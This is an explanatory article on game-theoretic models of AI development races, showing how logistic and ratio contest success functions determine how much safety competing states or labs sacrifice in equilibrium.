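# Logistic models of who wins an AI development race

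## The parts of the model and the logistic win probability

A logistic model of an AI race uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two sides compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI system, and each decides how much care to take. Care slows a side down, but a careless winner may cause a catastrophe that harms both. "Logistic" refers to the rule that turns the two sides' capabilities into their chances of winning. Under this rule, the more capable side is more likely to win but never certain to. Economists and political scientists use such models to study when competition pushes both sides to take risks that neither would take without a rival.

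The basic set-up comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which each team gets a score and the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that set-up but replaces the certain win with a logistic win probability.

### Sides, capability and safety

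The sides may be states or companies, and what counts as winning differs between models. Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two superpowers that compete for geopolitical supremacy by racing to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every economically relevant field. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the sides are frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models. They compete for commercial leadership, which the first lab to arrive can still lose, for instance because customers switch to a later model.

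Capability is whatever lets a side build the system sooner, such as computing power, research progress or money. Emery-Xu and colleagues take it as fixed before the race begins, reasoning that such races are usually too short for a state to expand its military budget much. Each side chooses its safety level, s, which is the probability that its AI causes no catastrophe if that side wins. A side with s = 0.85 therefore accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins.

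Safety work holds back capability because both use the same resources. In Gan's model, a lab divides its chips among serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them less dangerous. Both also take time. Roussel and colleagues point to capability checks and staged releases, which reduce risk but slow progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an older example from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests.

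The simplest way to write this cost is a straight line:

performance = capability − a·s

Here a is the safety tax, the performance a side loses for each unit of safety it adds. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. both set a = 1. Suppose one side has capability 1.2 and safety level 0.9, and its rival has capability 1.0 and safety level 0.6. Their performances are 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 and 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The less capable side is ahead because it has given up more safety.

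### From performance to a chance of winning

Economists call a rule that turns the sides' efforts into chances of winning a contest success function; "win probability function" says the same thing more plainly. Let d be one side's performance minus its rival's. The logistic rule gives that side a chance of winning of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m·d))

where e is the constant 2.718… and m, which is zero or more, is the steepness. The rival wins with probability 1 − p. Emery-Xu and colleagues write the rule as e^(m·k₁)/(e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), with k₁ and k₂ for the two performances. Dividing top and bottom by e^(m·k₁) turns this into the formula above.

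The formula is easier to grasp as odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

p/(1 − p) = e^(m·d)

Each extra unit of performance multiplies a side's odds of winning by e^m, whatever its starting level. The odds depend only on the difference in performance between the sides, so if both improve by the same amount, neither side's chance of winning changes.

| m·d | Odds of winning | Chance of winning, p | p·(1 − p) |
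|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 0.05 |

For a side that is behind, the same table gives the rival's chance of winning, so at m·d = −1 the rival wins 73 percent of the time and the side that is behind wins 27 percent. In the example above, the reckless side leads by 0.1. With a steepness of 5, m·d is 0.5 and the reckless side wins 62 percent of the time.

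The odds grow by a constant factor, but the chance of winning does not grow by a constant amount. Going from m·d = 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7. The exact rate comes from differentiating p with respect to d:

dp/dd = m·e^(−m·d)/(1 + e^(−m·d))²

One factor in this expression, 1/(1 + e^(−m·d)), is p. Another, e^(−m·d)/(1 + e^(−m·d)), is 1 − p. So one more unit of performance adds to the chance of winning at the rate

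m·p·(1 − p)

The rate changes with p, so it is accurate only for small additions of performance. It is highest when p is one half, where it equals m/4, and it approaches zero for a side far ahead or far behind. With m = 5, an extra 0.01 of performance adds about 1.25 percentage points to the win probability at parity, but less than a quarter of a point for a side already at 95 percent.

This marginal gain is the same for both sides, however unequal they are, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the product unchanged. Hirshleifer (1989) called this result "possibly surprising" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, an early source for the logistic rule in contests from battles to lawsuits. In an AI race, a leader and a laggard who each reduce safety by the same small amount gain the same extra chance of winning. The leader takes on more extra risk, though, because it is more likely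 to win and so to end up operating the less safe system.

### What steepness means

The steepness, m, measures how much the race depends on performance rather than luck. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety does not improve a side's odds. In the limit of infinite m, the side with the higher performance always wins, which is the rule Armstrong and colleagues used.

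Emery-Xu and colleagues call m decisiveness and link it to how well researchers understand the path ahead. They expect it to be low when a project has to search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when it is developing a new version of an existing technology. Their example is again the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast the remaining time accurately, and on their reading the race had become much more decisive. The example illustrates that m rises with understanding but doesn't provide a value for it, and they concede that m is hard to quantify.

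The value of m also depends on the units of performance. Roussel and colleagues write the steepness as 1/σ and draw their charts for σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, which correspond to m = 10 and m = 5. If two states are equally capable, but one is fully careful and the other is at s = 0.85, the second gains 0.15 of performance. It then wins 82 percent of the time at the higher steepness and 68 percent at the lower. Gan measures the lead in months of head start and writes the steepness as κ, with a value of 0.075 per month. A lead of one year then gives m·d = 0.9, which multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5 and gives it a 71 percent chance against a single rival. Gan's value is per month, while 5 and 10 are per unit of safety, so the smaller number does not mean a flatter race. None of these values was estimated from past races. Roussel and colleagues chose theirs for illustration, and Gan fitted κ so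 that racing labs in the model would put half their computing power into capability research.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

To say what a side will do with its chance of winning, the model needs a value for each way the race can end. The scale used throughout is:

- a safe win is worth 1;
- a safe loss, in which the rival wins and causes no catastrophe, is worth 1 − W;
- a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides, whoever caused it.

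W is the winner's advantage, which some papers call enmity. At W = 0, a side does not mind who wins as long as the winner is safe. At W = 1, a side gets no value from a rival's safe win. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both value a catastrophe at zero, which is the case C = 0, so at W = 1 a rival's safe win is exactly as bad as a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues added the cost C so that a catastrophe could be worse than losing, and they let C exceed 1 so that it could also outweigh everything a side would gain from a safe win.

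A side's expected payoff weighs these endings by their probabilities. For side 1, with safety level s₁ against a rival at s₂, it is

p·[s₁ − (1 − s₁)·C] + (1 − p)·[s₂·(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)·C]

The first bracket is the value of winning, and the second is the value of losing. The trade-off between capability and safety is that lowering s₁ raises p, because side 1 performs better, but also shrinks the first bracket, because a win is more likely to end badly. Side 1 has no control over s₂, which sets the value of losing and also affects p through the rival's performance.

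### Nash equilibrium

Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so modelers usually solve for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two equally capable sides have m = 5, a = 1, W = 1 and C = 0, and each is either careful (s = 1) or hasty (s = 0.8). When both make the same choice, each wins half the time. When only one is hasty, it leads by 0.2, so m·d = 1 and it wins 73 percent of the time. Each cell gives side 1's expected payoff and then side 2's.

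| | Side 2 careful | Side 2 hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 careful | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.58 |
| Side 1 hasty | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Side 1 does better by being hasty whether side 2 is careful (0.58 against 0.50) or hasty (0.40 against 0.27). The same holds for side 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to be hasty. Each then gets 0.40, although each would get 0.50 if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

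The result depends on the payoffs. If the loss from catastrophe rises to C = 1, a side that is hasty alone gets 0.44, less than the 0.50 it would get by staying careful, so mutual care is now an equilibrium. Mutual haste is one too, because a side that turns careful against a hasty rival falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same two patterns in a simpler game without a logistic curve, in which two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. If the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared expected loss from the added risk, the only equilibrium is for both to accelerate. Otherwise, mutual restraint is also possible, provided each country trusts the other to hold back.

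### What the model leaves out

In the logistic rule, the two chances of winning always add up to one, so somebody always wins. Abraham and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption in their basic game, where exactly one country develops the technology. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but that is hard to accept when somebody always wins. Raising σ lowers the front-runner's chance and raises the laggard's by the same amount, which only makes the winner harder to predict. Modelling a project that may fail for everyone would require a third outcome with its own probability. Abraham and colleagues add one in a later version of their game, where a round can pass without a winner while both countries collect returns from ordinary progress. Restraint is then easier to sustain if careful development earns higher returns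 in the meantime, especially if the wait is likely to be long.

Both sides also choose only once, at the same time, and the curve then gives the result, so neither can respond if the other pulls ahead. The curve's steepness stays fixed too, although the history of the atomic bomb suggests that it can rise as research advances. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, research creates a continuing hazard of disaster for everyone, and others see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

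Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing shortens the time available for safety research at every level of capability, so less of it is complete when each new level arrives. A fixed safety tax accounts for the care a side takes with its own system, but not for the safety knowledge that builds up over years and that racing leaves less time to develop.

Finally, the expected payoff above counts only the winner's safety level, as if the loser stopped work when the race ended. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limits, since a beaten state might go on to build its own system. How much this matters depends on how dangerous a latecomer's AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total and found that both sides then take less care, because each keeps less of the benefit of its own caution. The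 LessWrong forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a more hopeful result for a game in which each side either builds or pauses. If a loser's misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) can also cause a catastrophe in that game, and the risk is high enough, the only equilibrium is for both sides to pause. The two results are compatible because states in the first model can only adjust how carefully they race, whereas a side in the second can decline to build.

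## Why the curve is logistic, and how it differs from a ratio rule

Many S-shaped curves could turn a lead into a chance of winning, and nothing in the set-up of an AI race requires the logistic one. Economists derive it either from an assumption about luck or from a list of properties they want the rule to have. A small change to either argument produces the ratio rule instead, and the two rules can give different predictions about whether rivals will ever hold back.

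### Luck added to performance

Suppose that each side's result in the race is its performance plus a random shock, and that the higher result wins. The shock covers whatever performance leaves out, such as an idea that happens to work or a training run that fails. With performances k₁ and k₂ and shocks ε₁ and ε₂, side 1 wins when

k₁ + ε₁ > k₂ + ε₂

which is the same as saying that ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than the lead, d = k₁ − k₂. The win probability at a lead of d is therefore the chance that the rival's extra luck falls short of d, and the shape of the curve depends entirely on how the shocks are distributed.

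Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, a review of where such rules come from, trace the logistic to independent shocks with an extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution. The chance that a Gumbel shock falls below z is

G(z) = exp(−e^(−m·z))

where a larger m means less spread. The distribution is lopsided, with large strokes of good luck more common than equally large strokes of bad luck. For many kinds of trial, it is also roughly how the best result of a large number of tries varies, which makes it a natural choice for research in which a lab runs many experiments and keeps the best one.

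The proof is short. Fix side 1's shock at z. Side 2 then loses if its own shock is below z + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−m·(z + d))). Now write u for e^(−m·z), so that this probability becomes exp(−u·e^(−m·d)). If z is a Gumbel shock, u has the simple density e^(−u) on the positive numbers. Averaging over u gives

p = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u)·exp(−u·e^(−m·d)) du = 1/(1 + e^(−m·d))

which is exactly the logistic rule.

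This derivation ties the steepness m to the size of each side's shock, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28/m. Roussel and colleagues use m = 5 as one of their two values, which gives a standard deviation of 0.26. That is about a quarter of the performance gap between a fully careful side and a fully reckless one when the safety tax is 1. Gan's steepness of 0.075 per month of head start gives a standard deviation of about 17 months.

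Only luck that differs between the sides flattens the curve. A published discovery that helps both equally, or a chip shortage that delays both equally, cancels out of the comparison. Under the noise derivation, ignorance that adds the same delay to both projects would therefore not flatten the curve, although Emery-Xu and colleagues tied low steepness to poor understanding of the technology.

If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the curve is instead the probit, p = Φ(d/v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and v is the standard deviation of the difference between the two shocks. If the logistic and probit curves have the same slope at parity, they are hard to tell apart in a close race. Both give the leader a 73 percent chance of winning at m·d = 1, and at m·d = 2 the logistic gives 88 percent and the probit 89 percent. They differ more when one side is far behind; at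 m·d = 5, that side wins about once in 150 races under the logistic and once in 1,200 under the probit. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, suggest that researchers on conflict avoid the probit mainly because it has no simple formula. Convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing between the curves, as long as nobody relies on the model to estimate the chances of a side that is far behind.

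### Properties that lead to the curve

The other argument starts from axioms, meaning properties that the rule must satisfy. Formal work of this kind on contests began with the economist Stergios Skaperdas in 1996, as Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, recounts. The chances of winning must add up to one, and more effort must raise a contestant's own chance. Contestants who make the same effort must have the same chance. Finally, the odds between any two contestants must not depend on what a third one does. Together these properties imply that

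p₁ = f(x₁)/(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the efforts, and f is some increasing function that measures the effect of effort.

One more property fixes f. Suppose that adding the same amount c to everybody's effort leaves the odds unchanged:

f(x₁ + c)/f(x₂ + c) = f(x₁)/f(x₂)

Rearranging this shows that f(x + c)/f(x) is the same for every x, so adding c always multiplies f by the same factor. Exponentials are the only increasing functions with this property. So f(x) = e^(m·x), apart from a constant factor that cancels, and the rule is logistic.

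The condition about third parties is the easiest to doubt. Suppose labs A and B are evenly matched, and a lab C joins that copies B's methods so closely that B and C succeed or fail together. The axiom requires each lab to win a third of the time, but A should still win about half the time, because C would rarely beat A unless B did too. Labs that hire from the same pool and read the same papers may be closer to this case than to one where each lab's success is independent.

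With only two sides, the axioms don't single out the logistic. Yu notes that the proofs need at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two. The probit, for example, depends only on the gap between the efforts, treats the sides alike and raises a side's chance of winning as its effort rises, so it satisfies all the axioms for two sides. With a third contestant, the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C, and only the logistic satisfies this at every gap. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, for instance, A must beat C 88 percent of the time. For a race between two superpowers, the axioms can justify using the gap, but the exact curve still rests on the assumption about luck.

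Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) derive another difference form in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* by replacing the condition on third parties with a different one. For two contestants, it is a straight line, p₁ = ½ + ½·(h₁ − h₂), cut off at 0 and 1, where h₁ and h₂ measure the effect of each side's effort. A large enough lead therefore guarantees a win, and until that point the gain from extra effort doesn't depend on the rival. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages object that, under the usual condition, a team with no chance of winning a tournament could never beat any single opponent. This objection has little force against the logistic, which never puts anyone's chance at zero.

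The general formula can also let a race end without a winner, which the basic model cannot do. Jia and colleagues describe a version that adds a constant to the denominator, as though Nature were another contestant whose effort never changes. If Nature wins, none of the real contestants does. Adding the constant doesn't change the odds between the real contestants, but if they all try harder, a race without a winner becomes less likely.

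### The ratio form

Now change the last axiom so that *multiplying* every effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. The function f must then be a power, x^m, and the rule for two sides is

p₁ = x₁^m/(x₁^m + x₂^m)

This is the ratio form, or Tullock form, after the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win favors such as a government license. It remains the most common rule in the economics of contests. Since x^m equals e^(m·ln x), it can also be written as

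p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−m·(ln x₁ − ln x₂)))

The ratio form is therefore a logistic function of the logarithms of effort. Random shocks that multiply effort lead to the ratio form, and taking logarithms makes those shocks additive.

For m = 1, the ratio can be derived more simply. Suppose one lab runs 10 experiments and another runs 5 of the same kind, and the best result wins. Each of the 15 experiments is equally likely to be the best, so the first lab wins with probability 10/15. Jia and colleagues report a proof that innovation tournaments of this kind, and some patent races, are equivalent to ratio contests. In those patent races, spending raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at each moment, and the first firm to make it takes the prize. Gan builds on the same tradition but uses arrival dates in place of effort.

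With m = 1 in both rules, the stronger side's chances are:

| Efforts | Gap | Ratio | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 67% |
| 102 against 101 | 1 | 1.01 | 73% | 50.2% |
| 20 against 10 | 10 | 2 | 99.995% | 67% |

The difference form gives the same win probabilities for 2 against 1 as for 102 against 101, while the ratio form makes the second contest nearly even. In the last row, a tenfold increase on both sides leaves the ratio form's probabilities unchanged but turns a moderate advantage into near certainty under the difference form.

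Phrases such as "relative investment" can mean either a gap or a ratio, so readers have to check the formula. Roussel and colleagues define Δ as the front-runner's "relative capability advantage" but use it in the logistic as a gap. If the weaker side's capability is set to 1, the two readings give similar odds for small leads. With m = 10, a lead of 0.1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 as a gap and 2.6 to 1 as a ratio. When the front-runner has twice its rival's capability, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 as a gap and 1,024 to 1 as a ratio.

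The two forms also require different kinds of measurement. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages think the units of effort should not matter when effort means money or battalions. Units don't matter in the ratio form, but the difference form needs a new value of m whenever they change. The ratio form, however, needs a true zero, which the usual AI race model lacks. When performance is capability − a·s and a = 1, a fully careful side with capability 1 has a performance of 0. Under the ratio form, it would be certain to lose to any rival with a performance even slightly above 0. To use the ratio form here, a modeler would have to let safety reduce performance by a percentage, as in capability·e^(−a·s). The logarithm of that expression is ln(capability) − a·s, so the model is again a logistic with a linear safety tax.

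### When each rule allows peace

Hirshleifer proposed the difference form partly because the ratio form rules out two outcomes that occur in real conflicts, peace and one-sided submission. In the contest he analyzed, two sides compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an effort x and receives a payoff of V·p − x, where p is its share of the prize or its chance of winning all of it. In peace, neither side makes any effort and p is 1/2 for each. In one-sided submission, only one side makes an effort.

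Under the ratio form, neither peace, where neither side makes any effort, nor submission, where only one side does, can be a Nash equilibrium. In peace, either side could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent with the smallest effort. In submission, the active side wins for certain with any effort above zero, so whatever amount it chooses, it would do better with slightly less.

Under the difference form, a side that breaks the peace with a small effort gains only a little. At parity, a unit of effort raises its chance of winning by m/4 at the margin, so the first unit brings in V·m/4 and uses up 1. Peace therefore holds if V is no more than 4/m. Hirshleifer's example has m = 0.04 and V = 100, which is exactly the limit. To produce a case where one side submits, Hirshleifer raised one side's value of the prize to 400 and left the other's at 100. The table compares these results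 with the equilibria of the ratio form with m = 1 for the same prizes.

| Value of the prize to each side | Difference form: efforts | Payoffs | Ratio form: efforts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 400 and 100 | 65.8 and 0 | 307.4 and 6.7 | 64 and 16 | 256 and 4 |

In the second row, the side that submits under the difference form still wins 6.7 percent of the time. It does better than under the ratio form, where it spends 16 for a 20 percent chance of winning.

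The contrast comes from the return to effort, meaning how much one more unit raises a side's chance of winning. When both sides exert the same effort x, the return is m/4 under the difference form, whatever x is, and m/(4x) under the ratio form. With m = 1, the ratio form's return is 25 percentage points per unit when both efforts are 1 and 0.25 points when both are 100. This return rises without limit as effort approaches zero, which is why peace fails under the ratio form. It falls as efforts grow, so both sides stop at a moderate level.

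The difference form has no such check on rising effort. With m = 0.04 again and a prize worth 150 to both sides, each side would now like to lead by 32.9, but they cannot both lead. If one side's effort is 32.9, the other's best reply is 65.8, and the first side's best reply is then 98.8. At that point catching up is no longer worth the effort, so the side that is behind drops to zero. Its rival then cuts back to 32.9, and the cycle begins again. No pair of fixed efforts is stable, so an equilibrium exists only if at least one side chooses its effort at random.

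Hirshleifer left those cases open. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proved that the two-sided contest always has exactly one equilibrium, of one of four types. Besides peace and submission, the types are "insurgency", in which the stronger side makes a fixed effort while the weaker one switches at random between doing nothing and attacking in force, and "war", in which both sides randomize. The result holds for normal as well as logistic shocks, so it does not depend on the exact curve. With uniform shocks, which make the curve a straight line, insurgency almost disappears.

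Activity is even rarer with more contestants. Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, found that at most one contestant is active when noise is high or intermediate. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) reports that when noise is low enough, each contestant either always bids zero or sometimes bids close to the second-highest value that any contestant places on the prize. As a literal model of AI spending, this contest is a poor fit for an industry in which several labs invest heavily at once.

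The misfit is partly due to the assumption that each extra unit of effort reduces a side's payoff by the same amount. At any pair of efforts, one more unit adds the same chance of winning for both sides, so if they value the prize differently, they cannot both be content with an effort above zero. Hirshleifer pointed out that this obstacle can disappear if each extra unit reduces the payoff by more than the last. In the AI race models, a side improves its performance by taking on more risk, which matters more to a side that is likelier to win, so two unequal sides can both be content with giving up some safety. As in Hirshleifer's model, the marginal gain in the chance of winning is finite when the sides are level, so two rivals can remain fully careful if the prize is small enough or the race noisy enough.

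Peace can also be an equilibrium under a ratio rule. Yu derives one in which each contestant has a headstart, a fixed amount b that counts toward winning even without effort. For two equal contestants with m = 1, the first one's chance is (b + x₁)/(2b + x₁ + x₂). The gain from the first unit of effort is then 1/(4b) instead of infinity, and peace is an equilibrium whenever V is at most 4b. A lab or state with a stock of chips, staff and earlier research has a headstart in this sense. Peace fails under the plain ratio form because that form assumes contestants start with nothing, which isn't true of any serious contender in an AI race.

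### Which rule suits AI

Hirshleifer's other argument for the difference form came from battle. A side gains most from reinforcements when they take it from slightly weaker than the enemy to slightly stronger, and the logistic is steepest at that point. The ratio form is steepest when a side is still behind, or at zero effort if m is 1 or less. Ewerhart proved that no smooth rule that treats the sides alike and depends only on the ratio of efforts can be steepest at parity. The battle argument rests on evidence about armies, though, and applies to absolute additions of force. The ratio form has the same feature for percentage increases, because a 1 percent increase in a lab's effort raises its chance of winning most when the labs are level.

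For AI, the choice of quantity to put into the formula matters more. The inputs to AI grow exponentially, so the gap in computing power between two labs can widen every year even if neither improves its relative position. Suppose one lab has twice the compute of its rival, and both labs' compute grows tenfold. A difference form in raw compute would raise the leader's chance of winning from 73 percent (the first row of the earlier table) to near certainty (the last row), merely because the industry had grown. A ratio form in compute would leave the chances unchanged.

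A common working assumption is that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount. In symbols, k = b·ln x, where x is compute and b is now the capability gained per unit of ln x. Then e^(m·k) = x^(m·b), so the logistic in capability is a ratio form in compute, with exponent m·b. On this assumption the two rules are equivalent, provided that the logistic rule uses gaps in capability and the ratio rule uses ratios of compute.

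The same reasoning applies to leads measured in time. If compute doubles every six months, an illustrative figure, a lab a year ahead has four times its rival's compute for as long as the growth lasts. With Gan's steepness, that lab's odds are about 2.5 to 1, the same as a ratio form in compute would give with an exponent of 0.65.

The logistic and ratio forms agree only if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, which may not hold. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, a lab with a small lead may get more out of each additional chip than its rival does. Its performance advantage would then grow even if the ratio of compute stayed the same, and a ratio form in compute would understate its chances. If capability rose in direct proportion to compute, the right input to the logistic would be the gap in raw compute. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives a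 family of rules that includes the ratio form, the logistic, and intermediate cases. Choosing among them would take data on how inputs turned into wins in past contests.

The relation between compute and capability also affects how much performance a lab loses by working on safety. Under the logarithmic assumption, a lab that moves 20 percent of its compute from capability research to safety work loses about 0.22·b of performance, whether it has a thousand chips or a million. This supports using the same safety tax, a, for both labs, as long as the same share of compute also reduces risk by the same amount for each. If a given reduction in risk instead takes a fixed number of chips, the larger lab gives up a smaller share of its compute and so loses less performance than its rival.

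## How much safety each side gives up when capabilities are known

If each side knows how capable the other is, it can work out how much care its rival will take and how much it should take itself. Armstrong and colleagues solved this case for a race that the better performer always wins, and found that equally capable teams take no care at all. Under the logistic rule, equally capable teams may still give up some safety, but not all of it. A short formula in m, a, W and C gives the amount they give up.

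### When the better performer always wins

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a = 1, C = 0 and only the winner's safety counts. Suppose the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/W, or full safety if Δ is at least W, and wins for certain.

Suppose W = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, so that the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team has 0.2 less capability, so it would have to lower its safety to 0.2 to draw level. A win at that safety is worth 0.2, and losing to the leader is worth the same, (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it gets from losing. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives its rival no reason to overtake.

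When the teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and both choose zero safety. Two equal teams at the same safety level s each win half the time, and winning is worth s·W more to a team than losing. By taking slightly less care than its rival, a team turns an even chance into a certain win, which gains it s·W/2 for almost no extra risk. The rival has the same incentive, so the undercutting ends only when both teams reach zero safety. This happens for any W above zero. A worse catastrophe (a higher C) doesn't prevent it, because the gain of s·W/2 doesn't depend on C.

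Exact parity is rare, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum μ. With n teams, the average lead of the first over the second is μ/(n + 1). If μ is no more than W, the average risk of catastrophe is

1 − μ/(W·(n + 1))

With μ = 1 and W = 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. It is higher with five because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when there are more teams. Raising μ to 2 lowers the risk for two teams to 42 percent, because their capabilities are then usually further apart and skimping on safety makes less difference to who wins.

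### The logistic race at parity

The collapse at parity depends on a team being able to decide the race with an arbitrarily small cut in safety. Under the logistic rule, a small cut raises the chance of winning only slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that, under this rule, the race has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, for every steepness above zero. They found a general formula for it only in the limit of infinite steepness.

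At parity, however, the equilibrium conditions reduce to a formula. The derivation below and the numerical examples in the rest of the section are original calculations from the payoffs given earlier, not published results.

The first step is to collect the terms in side 1's expected payoff:

p·s₁·(1 + C) + (1 − p)·s₂·(1 + C − W) − C

Now let side 1 add a little safety. This makes a win less likely to end in catastrophe, which is worth p·(1 + C) per unit of safety. It also lowers performance by a per unit, which reduces the chance of winning by a·m·p·(1 − p). What side 1 loses with that chance is the difference in value between winning and losing:

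G₁ = s₁·(1 + C) − s₂·(1 + C − W)

Unless side 1 is already fully careful, its best safety level is the one at which the gain equals the loss:

p·(1 + C) = a·m·p·(1 − p)·G₁

Dividing by p gives

1 + C = a·m·(1 − p)·G₁

When equal sides choose the same safety level s, p is one half and G₁ is s·W. The condition becomes 1 + C = a·m·s·W/2, so

s* = 2(1 + C)/(a·m·W)

If the formula gives more than 1, both sides choose full safety.

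With a = 1, m = 4, W = 1 and C = 0, s* is 0.5. Each side then wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. A side that lowered its safety to 0.4 would win 60 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.24. Raising its safety to 0.6 would also give 0.24. If both sides were fully careful, each would get 0.5, so the race halves each side's expected payoff.

### Why there is only one solution

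Setting the gain equal to the loss could in principle pick out a minimum, or one of several peaks. It doesn't here. The net benefit of a little more safety is

p·[(1 + C) − a·m·(1 − p)·G₁]

At s₁ = 0, G₁ is zero or negative because W is at most 1, so more safety always helps at first. As s₁ rises, side 1 performs worse, so 1 − p rises, and G₁ rises as well. Once G₁ is positive, the product (1 − p)G₁ keeps rising. The net benefit of more safety can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, so the payoff has a single peak. Whatever the rival does, each side has exactly one best response, which always includes some safety.

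Equal sides can't settle on different safety levels either. If side 1 were more careful, it would be less likely to win than side 2 and would gain more by winning. If side 2's choice were its best response to side 1's, side 1 would do better by cutting its safety. So the only equilibrium at parity is for both to choose s*.

If the rival cuts its safety, it performs better, so 1 − p rises and G₁ rises or stays the same, which makes side 1 want to cut its safety too. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team repeatedly takes a little less care until the race reaches equilibrium. In the logistic version, that process stops at s*.

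When W = 1 and C = 0, side 1's payoff is p·s₁, or p·(1 − r₁), where r₁ is the safety it gives up. The race then also matches a contest that economists had already studied, in which the sides bid r₁ and r₂ for a prize worth 1 and only the winner pays its bid. Yates (2011), in *Winner-pay contests*, proved that under weak assumptions about the win probability function, such contests have exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomizes.

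The size of the bids does depend on that function. *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests* (Shunda, 2010) solves the ratio form, where two contestants each bid a share m/(m + 2) of the prize, which is above zero for any positive m. Under the logistic, each side bids 1 − 2/m if m is above 2, and nothing otherwise. Full safety can therefore be an equilibrium under the logistic, which is another case of the difference form allowing peace when the plain ratio form does not.

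### What raises or lowers safety

The table gives the equilibrium at parity for several cases with a = 1. Since both sides choose s*, the risk of catastrophe is 1 − s*.

| Steepness, m | Winner's advantage, W | Cost of catastrophe, C | Safety, s* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |

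Doubling the steepness halves the safety level, unless the sides were fully careful to begin with. The sides choose their safety levels based on the steepness they believe in. If both think that m is 10 when it is really 4, they choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.5. Each still wins half the time, so neither gains from the extra risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that if hype leads leaders to believe wrongly that progress on a technology is fast and certain, they may cut safety for an advantage that does not exist.

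If n equal sides race under the logistic rule, the 2 in the formula becomes n/(n − 1). In the first case of the table, safety falls from 0.5 with two sides to 0.31 with five, but it never falls below 0.25, no matter how many sides join.

#### The winner's advantage

Safety rises unevenly as W falls. At m = 10 and C = 0, the risk is 80 percent when W is 1, still 60 percent when W is 0.5, and zero only once W falls to 0.2. In their simulations, Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the risk in a steep race can approach its maximum even when W is fairly low. In such a race, a modest improvement in relations would therefore do little to reduce the risk between bitter rivals, but could remove most of it between sides that already have much in common.

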